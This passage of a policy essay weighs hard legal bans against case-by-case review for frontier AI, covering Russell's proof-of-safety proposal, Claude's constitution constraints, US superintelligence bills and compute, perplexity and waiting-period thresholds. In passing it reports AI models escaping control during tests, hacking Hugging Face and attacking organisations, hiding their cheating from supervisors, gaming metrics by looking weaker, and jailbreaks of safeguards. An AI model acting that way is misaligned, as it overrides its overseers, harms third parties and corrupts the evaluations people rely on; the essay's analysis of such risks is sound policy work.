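Even 30 million realistic tests would not cover deliberate attempts to make a system fail. The calculation treats requests as random draws, but an attacker searches for one that works. If one prompt in ten billion gets round a model's safeguards, 30 million random tests have a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and publish it, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it.

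Russell's Senate testimony describes an example from his research group in which Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style. The programs' results in ordinary games had not revealed this weakness.

A developer would therefore need an argument that covers essentially every input. Russell and his co-authors call formal proof the gold standard. Such a proof shows mathematically that software has a certain property. Some supporters of strict limits on AI think this is too much to require. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. A proof depends on assumptions about the real world that may be wrong.

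Narrower claims are easier to support. A developer may not need to predict a model's behaviour to show that it cannot copy itself. If the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware limits transfers to unapproved addresses to ten gigabytes a day, a full copy would take 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. This approach does not help with advice on weapons, where the answer itself does the harm, or once a developer has published the weights. Russell wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, but he also noted that users can easily remove safeguards from open models. They could presumably remove the shutdown code too.

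Physical and software barriers can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Breaking into computers is on Russell's list, but a duty to prove safety before release would not have prevented this incident, because it happened during testing. A ban meant to stop such escapes would have to apply from the first test in which a model could do damage.

### A law that no present system could satisfy

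If developers had to prove all this, they would probably have to withdraw every current language model. Russell accepts this. He told the Senate that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria, and "If that's not possible, so be it." He thinks the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, not on what developers can currently achieve. In the webinar he imagined an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers, and the companies tell the regulator they cannot offer guarantees because they do not know how the birds work.

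Russell applied the same reasoning when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, says that Russell objected to treating safety as something developers might fit into the extra time. He said that a new aircraft may fly only once it has passed its tests, even if that takes more than a year.

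Russell is right that a developer's inability to meet a standard does not make the danger any smaller. But that doesn't mean every behaviour on his list deserves such a strict standard. Losing all present language models might be justified to stop a system from escaping human control. It would be hard to justify to prevent defamation, for which courts can award damages. Russell also compares AI with medicines, but medicines are subject to licensing rather than a hard legal limit. Regulators approve medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects if the benefits are greater.

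Another objection is that strict rules would help competitors abroad. Taylor quotes Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, who feared that countries which make innovation too difficult will come to depend on China. Russell replies that China may have the strictest AI regulation in the world. According to the post on global red lines, Chinese providers of generative AI must already demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, which is much like the duty of proof Russell proposes. No language model is fully resistant to jailbreaks, yet Chinese companies offer such models to the public, so the authorities evidently accept evidence well short of proof.

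### Safety cases with stated uncertainty

A legislature could openly adopt that middle course by accepting a safety case instead of a proof, provided the developer states its uncertainty. Russell and his co-authors mention safety cases as a possible condition for certification. They use the British defence ministry's definition, which requires an argument showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a model that only vetted biologists can use would therefore not justify releasing it to everyone.

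Suppose a developer argues that its model refuses all but one in 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, and that a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, one request in a million succeeds. But the same disguised wording may get past both. If that happens with one request in 10,000, the overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. An honest safety case would give the full range of possible failure rates and explain that the actual rate depends on how often the safeguards fail together.

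*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to make such estimates, based on methods from other high-risk industries. It criticises current assessments for relying on selective testing and unwritten assumptions. Writing the assumptions down lets a regulator or a rival expert challenge them, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

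Such a law could still be a hard legal limit if the statute fixed the threshold. If the statute forbade release unless the whole range lay below one in ten million, the developer in the example could not release its model, however useful it was. Legislators could combine a fixed threshold for an AI system copying itself with licensing for milder harms.

They would also have to decide whether a single provoked failure counts as a breach. If it did, a company could get a rival's product withdrawn by paying someone to jailbreak it. The European ban on sexual images reduces this problem with a test of whether the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible.

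### Absolute constraints in Claude's constitution

Developers make a similar choice between rules and judgement when they train a model. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Most of the document explains values and considerations for Claude to weigh, but a few "hard constraints" are absolute. BestHub's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution* lists seven. Claude must never:

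- help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction
- join in an attack on vital infrastructure or on systems that keep people safe
- write software meant to do damage
- weaken Anthropic's oversight of its models
- take part in killing or disempowering most of humanity
- help anyone seize illegal and absolute control
- generate child sexual abuse material

These constraints, like a hard legal limit, apply whatever the benefits in a given case. Anthropic wants Claude to respect them even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires breaking them.

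Like the legal economists, Askell and Carlsmith find rules predictable but ill-suited to situations nobody foresaw. They consider firm rules most useful when errors would do severe harm, when the model's judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. For example, a user who knows that Claude weighs every argument has a reason to keep inventing new ones.

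For everything else, Anthropic generally prefers judgement, because it expects a capable model, like an experienced professional, to handle cases that a checklist would miss. It also worries that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's whole character. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this did them no good, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Legislators do not have this problem, since a badly drafted speed limit hardly changes a driver's character.

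Judgement can also produce something close to a rule. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could misuse the answer. Legislators reason in the same way when they accept an over-inclusive ban, which restricts many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones.

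The absolute constraints still require some judgement. Claude must never give "significant uplift" to an attack with biological weapons, so it has to decide what counts as significant. Anthropic intends the constraints for flagrant cases and leaves doubtful ones to Claude's wider judgement.

The great advantage of a trained constraint over a statute is that it can affect every conversation as it happens, without an inspector. But training only makes compliance more likely, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. During a test in the summer of 2026, a Claude model attacked three organisations, so its training did not reliably prevent one of the behaviours on Russell's list.

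Anthropic can also change the constraints. It expects to revise the constitution and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Zvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company could not make changes secretly, because discussion of the text will spread through the training data and future models will know about it. That may discourage Anthropic from weakening a constraint, but would not stop it from doing so.

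Outsiders also struggle to judge how well the constraints work. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that a model trained to use judgement can always offer a complicated reason for its misconduct. Some employees might accept the reason, and the company might then miss a serious warning. A breach of an absolute constraint is harder to excuse. Under a law like Russell's, Anthropic could include its hard constraints in a safety case, but it would also have to show how often Claude breaks them, especially when people try to make it do so.

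## Laws that would forbid capabilities or their development

Russell would let developers release any system they could prove safe. Other proposals would apply earlier, during development. They could therefore prevent attacks like those that models from OpenAI and Anthropic made during tests in summer 2026, but only if someone could recognise the forbidden capability before a model used it.

### Four proposals from autumn 2026

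Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the strictest proposal on 23 September. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Developers would also have to pause work on "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and could review models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

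Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the department would decide what counts as advanced AI and could move the threshold as the technology improved. Developers would have to give the department access to their data centres and computer systems. The pause would therefore become a permit system, while the ban on superintelligence would stay.

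Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban models that improve themselves recursively, with each version building a better one. He would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency. Employees who disabled a safeguard or a kill switch would face criminal penalties.

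Anthropic's chief executive opposes a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants Congress to let the government block both releases and internal training runs that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His proposal would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

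Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

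| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | How it ends | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | A system matches or exceeds human cognition, or could disempower humanity | Congress, with a new department applying the ban | Only by repeal | Prison, dissolution of the company, destruction of the system |
| Khanna's ban | A model improves itself, or changes its own objectives or controls | A new licensing agency | When safeguards exist and the agency approves | Licences, resident auditors, criminal penalties for individuals |
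| Amodei's plan | A release or training run poses an unacceptable risk | A qualified agency | When the developer's safety measures catch up | Orders to stop, with outside evaluators inside each company |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI reaches an agreed level relative to people | The companies, by agreement | The companies raise the limit as they prove safeguards | Nothing specified |

Only the Sanders–Casar ban is meant to be a hard legal limit in the full sense. Khanna's is a moratorium that leads to licensing. Under Amodei's plan, officials would judge case by case what is "unacceptable", as they would have judged what was "unreasonable" under New York's original bill, though the plan's waiting period is closer to a rule. Altman and Brockman's limits would bind nobody. In *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) points out that OpenAI names no government role and no means of enforcement.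 Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break American antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's approval anyway.

None of the four was law in early December. The Sanders–Casar bill was introduced as H.R. 10538, but it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda, but according to Wilkins it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. President Trump can veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the likely veto as a reason to write a light-touch law instead. At the end of September, Khanna had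 shared only a summary of his bill and was still planning to introduce it. Amodei's plan is an outline for legislators, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Calls for a ban predate these bills. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent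 AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. The British government has indicated that it wants international principles before any AI bill of its own.

### Whether the ban would already cover existing models

Under the sponsors' summary, a system is a superintelligence if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. Whether developers have already built one depends on almost every part of this definition.

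The bill's definition of superintelligence uses the phrase "match or exceed", so it covers AI that only equals humans. People usually reserve the word for AI that is far better than humans. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) instead gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, a model that only matched a person would be legal.

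The summary does not specify which "human" a model would be compared with. The best models of December 2026 know more law, medicine and chemistry than an average adult and write better computer code. The comparison with specialists is closer, but the models often win. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research and found that it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion. A model would have to do much more if the standard were the best person alive at each task.

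**"Cognitive."** This excludes physical skill. A model does not escape the ban because it cannot fold laundry.

The definition requires "a broad range of domains or tasks", rather than all or most of them, so a model could fail at many things and still qualify. The word "or" widens the definition further, because a system that only wrote software could qualify by matching programmers on a broad range of tasks within that one domain.

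**"Can easily be modified to exhibit."** ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with puzzles that people can solve. According to ARC Prize, the test's organiser, the same OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% when the testers used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. If a change of setup counts as an easy modification, a developer can't show that its model is legal by pointing to a low score.

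Read naturally, these words would probably already cover GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A developer could reply that "human" must mean the best experts, since otherwise the law would order the destruction of products that people use every day. A court might well accept this, because the bill's title and the rest of its design suggest that it is aimed at something more powerful than current products. But if the court rejected the argument, the developer's staff would risk 20 years in prison. American courts have struck down criminal laws that were less vague, as Montana's courts did with the state's speed law.

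The other half of the definition covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, and it would not cover a model just because it did well on exams. It is also very hard to test, because testers cannot let a system attempt it. The definition is broader than it first appears, since disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A model that could hack several federal agencies might be able to undermine the government while being nowhere near able to control the world.

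Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban some systems that are not yet superintelligent. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Present models fit this list more plainly than the main definition. Anthropic concluded that its September model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a program that reads X-rays would remain legal,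 but it is much less clear that any general-purpose frontier model would.

Legislators could narrow the main definition by dropping "match or", using the best human experts as the comparison, and replacing "a broad range" with "most". But the law would then apply only once a system outperforms the best experts in most fields, when it may be too late to supervise its destruction.

### What a law could measure

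A clearer definition would still need a test that officials could apply. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest quantity to check. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion units of text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer would know this figure before training starts, and inspectors could check it against records of chips and electricity.

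A fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year, because the same compute produces more capability as methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a limit of 10^27 operations will permit a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10^27. The formula also leaves out much of what makes a recent model capable, including reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning about each answer.

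A cap could instead cover all the compute a company uses for AI research, which would force the company to choose which experiments to run. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports such caps in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei had considered them in September but now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. Parekh adds that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, so chipmakers and their investors have a strong interest in which method legislators choose.

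Capability thresholds require somebody to judge whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks disputes over those judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Disputes can arise over the test setup, since the same model scored well below a threshold of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and above it with another. A law would have to specify the setup as well as the score, and developers could then work around both.

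OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has four words, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is about 3.2. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among about three words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1. (Models in fact predict fragments of words, which does not change the idea.)

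Perplexity has advantages as a legal trigger. It is a single number that a regulator with access to the model could compute cheaply on a secret set of texts. It falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, so a perplexity threshold would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that prediction improves very regularly as developers add compute, data and parameters. A company could therefore forecast, before a large training run, roughly what perplexity the model would reach.

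Kaplan, now at Anthropic, nevertheless opposes the idea. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A law based only on perplexity would treat two models alike if they predicted text equally well, even if one had been trained far more on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

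He also considers the measure easy to game. Under a legal limit, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, and could easily make it predict text badly. Regulators could ask for a version from earlier in training, but they would have to know that it existed. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions. That would be unfortunate, because models can learn to cheat on their tasks during this kind of training.

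Kaplan works for a competitor with its own plan, but his arguments do not depend on trusting him, and the objection about gaming seems especially hard to answer. The comparison to people is also a problem, because Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next word better than humans did. Any limit that used perplexity to define how far AI may exceed human ability would start from a point that AI passed years ago, when nobody thought it superintelligent. Officials might use perplexity as one of several signals when choosing which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

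### Limits on AI that builds AI

Khanna and Amodei both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, which requires a different kind of definition. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

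A ban on recursive self-improvement has to specify how much of AI development can be left to AI. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a strict reading of Khanna's ban could cover ordinary work at all of them, while a loose reading might exempt any work in which an employee clicked to approve each step. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a more modest bill, would have federal evaluators collect the facts needed to set that limit. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they could request developers' internal estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and would test whether a frontier model can carry out AI research by itself.

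Under Amodei's waiting period, no one would have to decide how much automation is too much. The rule would allow any AI help from a model that is at least 60 to 90 days old or not much more capable than the last one. An inspector could check the model's age, but the agency would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable. The agency could also lengthen the wait.

Two estimates suggest that a wait of up to 90 days would delay AI progress by five months or less, whereas Amodei had hoped that slower development might give "an extra year or two". A simple example with invented figures shows why the delay could be short. If a new model appears every 60 days and makes research 10% faster than the one before, a 60-day wait keeps researchers one model behind, and work that would have taken 365 days takes about 401. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would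 delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result from a much more detailed model of AI progress. They find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five.

The two estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are. But regardless of the details, the effect is small because a company that has to hold back only its newest model still has one that is almost as good.

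Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres per hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland is less critical and sees some value in practising the method. An agency could start with a 60-day wait and extend it to 300 days if it found reason to. A waiting period is therefore more useful for giving officials an existing rule they can adjust when needed than for the delay it first imposes.

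Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

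Part of the disagreement was over whether automated research would lead to explosive growth. The academics were more sceptical of this than the company researchers, and someone who doubts it has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban. The case for transparency does not depend on that forecast. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at research for internal use, out of public view. If they are right, outsiders will need reports from inside the companies whether or not there is a red line to enforce. Twenty-five prominent people are not a representative sample, and the interviews took place before the rapid progress and the escapes of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

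### Whether development would move abroad

The most common objection to a national ban is that other countries would continue development. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

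The objection combines two fears, one of which is that American companies would move abroad. They could register an office elsewhere in a week, but they would also need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, the electricity to run them and staff willing to emigrate. The United States already controls exports of such chips, and Congress could forbid American companies and citizens to do the banned work abroad, so relocation seems the smaller of the two problems.

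The other fear is that Chinese companies, which are some months behind, would overtake the American ones. Whether this would happen depends on how long the limit lasts. If the American lead were eight months, a waiting period that delayed American companies by four months would halve it. A permanent ban would erase the lead within eight months and then offer no protection, unless other countries stopped too.

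Amodei thinks the United States can make AI safer and still keep its lead over China. Stanton quotes his proposal to combine domestic regulation with strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better security for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation (training one company's model on the outputs of another's). These measures would slow China down while American companies took more care. They would probably not slow it enough to allow a pause of several years, and Amodei does not propose one.

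Lifland believes that safety requires several years. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, and that pausing first would show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Sanders and Casar would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, and Khanna's bill calls for enforceable agreements and targeted export controls. However, an unconditional statute would give a negotiator less to offer. A government that has already permanently forbidden its companies to build superintelligence, regardless of what China does, cannot offer that ban in exchange for a Chinese one.

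The two sides of this dispute disagree about whether superintelligence could be controlled. If its builders could control it, the first country to build it would gain an enormous advantage, and a ban in one country would hand that advantage to another. If nobody could control it, building it first would bring no such advantage, and it would matter little which country did so. Each country would then have a reason to stop even if the other did not, since stopping would remove at least one source of the danger. Amodei believes that control is achievable with enough care. Most supporters of a permanent ban doubt it, so they find the argument about China much less persuasive.

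### Overbreadth and capture

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar replied in effect that the bill leaves room for this, and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs himself. Narrow medical systems would remain legal, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and science has come from general-purpose models that the bill's definition appears to cover. The critics are therefore right that the bill as currently written is too broad.

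The overbreadth objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence. Someone who believes such a system would probably escape control has little reason to count its medical uses as a loss, because nobody would be able to benefit from them. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who share his view could accept a good deal of overbreadth, while those who think the danger small or distant could accept almost none. Better drafting will not settle that disagreement, but it would still help to spare the many systems that neither side fears. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

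Amodei faces the opposite suspicion, that his rules would suit his own company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, focuses on who stands to benefit most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions this charge of self-interest among the accusations Anthropic has faced for supporting regulation.

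The economic argument behind the charge is reasonable. As an invented example, if testing, audits and resident evaluators cost $200 million a year, they would take a third of one per cent of revenue from a company with $60 billion in annual sales, and 20% from one with $1 billion. Large companies can also afford lawyers to help officials decide what "unacceptable" means. A threshold that rewards good safeguards favours a company that has already built them, and tighter controls on chips for China would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

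Other parts of the plan would burden Anthropic more than its competitors. A waiting period most restricts the company with the best model, because followers are not yet at the frontier and gain time to catch up. Companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and for protection from lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a mostly critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly agrees with Amodei's position that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not shield a company from liability.

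Not every proposal came from the industry. Khanna said he based his bill on talks with non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not on what AI executives wanted. Companies could still capture his licensing agency later, since they would have most of the experts and a strong interest in its decisions. A flat ban would give them less to lobby the agency about, although they could lobby Congress to repeal it. They would also lobby over the definition of "advanced" AI in the Sanders–Casar bill, which can be changed. An outsider can judge a proposal by its effects, whatever its author hopes to gain. Judged that way, the greater danger in Amodei's plan is that the agency would be too dependent on the companies to refuse them.

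### International negotiations

All these proposals would work better if other countries adopted them. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In early December 2026 governments had no such agreement. The deadline was ambitious, since negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chemical weapons were easier to define than the AI red lines are.

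The United Nations has been unable to win the support of the United States, the leading AI power, for an international framework on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for one within a year, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. In the same September week that Sanders and Casar published their bill, Trump repeated in his speech to the General Assembly his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports.

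Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

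An incident channel could help in a crisis, and governments often take such modest steps before negotiating a treaty. But neither country has agreed to limit what its companies may build or to let the other inspect them. "Human control" could mean anything from banning superintelligence to requiring that someone supervise a chatbot, which may be why both leaders could support it.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to try to bring more countries into an agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure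 of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could reach the countries that matter most. But the four subjects resemble the disclosure laws of California and New York more than a ban. Governments could sign it without forbidding anything. For a ban, they would still need to decide which capability to prohibit, how inspectors would measure it, and what would happen to a country that built it.

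## Where the boundary between prohibition and judgement should lie

A hard legal limit prevents officials from permitting a disastrous act by mistake, but it also blocks some acts that would have done good. It is therefore attractive only under certain conditions.

### Five conditions

A hard limit has more to recommend it when:

- the harm would be extreme, or nobody could undo it
- people can tell from the definition which acts it covers
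- few of those acts have a legitimate purpose
- the authorities can detect a breach before the harm occurs
- whoever would otherwise decide is under strong pressure to cross the line

A ban without a usable definition or timely detection will not work, however terrible the harm it is meant to prevent, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. If a ban can work, the size of the harm and the number of legitimate exceptions determine whether it is worth having. Pressure to release a product is a reason to write the limit into law instead of trusting a company's policy or a regulator's discretion. It cannot justify a ban by itself, because companies face it with nearly all their products, most of which should be legal.

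None of the conditions has a natural cut-off, so two people can accept all five and still disagree about a particular act. A simple calculation shows how the conditions trade off against one another.

### A ban compared with review

The figures in this illustration are invented. One percent of the acts in a class, such as releases of a certain kind of model, are harmful, and each harmless act is worth 5. A regulator who reviews every act misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 10% of the harmless ones.

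A ban that everyone obeys prevents all the harm but gives up the value of every harmless act:

0.99 × 5 = 4.95 lost per act.

Review gives up only a tenth of that value, but some harm gets through. If a harmful act costs 1,000, review loses

(0.99 × 0.10 × 5) + (0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000) = 0.495 + 1 = 1.495 per act,

so it is much better than the ban. If a harmful act costs 10,000, review loses 0.495 + 10 = 10.495, and the ban is better. The two are equal when a harmful act costs 4,455.

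More generally, if people with harmless purposes obey the ban, it is the better choice when

cost of a harmful act > (harmless share × share of those that review allows × value of each) ÷ (harmful share × (share that review misses − share that evades the ban)).

The break-even point moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Change to the illustration | Cost of a harmful act at which a ban and review are equal |
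|---|---|
| No change | 4,455 |
| Each harmless act is worth only 0.5 | about 446 |
| Pressure on reviewers makes them miss 30% of harmful acts | 1,485 |
| Better tests mean they miss only 1% | 44,550 |
| 5% of harmful acts evade the ban | 8,910 |
| 10% or more evade the ban | None, because review is always better |

The last row matters most for AI. If 20% of harmful acts happen despite the ban and each causes a loss of 10,000, the loss under the ban is 4.95 + 20 = 24.95 per act, more than twice the loss under review. The gap widens as the harm grows. If each harmful act causes a loss of one million, the loss per act is about 2,005 under the ban and about 1,000 under review. A ban that people evade more often than reviewers make mistakes is therefore worse at any size of harm. Someone who argues that a danger is too great for anything short of a ban also has to show that people would obey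 it.

However, some of the people who would evade a ban would also hide from a reviewer. If the same 20% of harmful acts escaped both, reviewers would miss 28% in all, made up of those acts and a tenth of the rest, and the ban would again be better once the harm from each act exceeded about 5,570. The choice therefore depends largely on how many people would submit to review but evade a ban. Some probably would, because a reviewer might approve their plans. For the largest training runs there may be few, since a huge data centre is hard to hide under either kind of law.

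Nobody knows the real values of these numbers for frontier AI, so the calculation cannot settle any actual case. It also rests on the assumption that a legislature must choose between a ban and review, but some of the most durable safety laws use both.

### Risk bands in British workplaces

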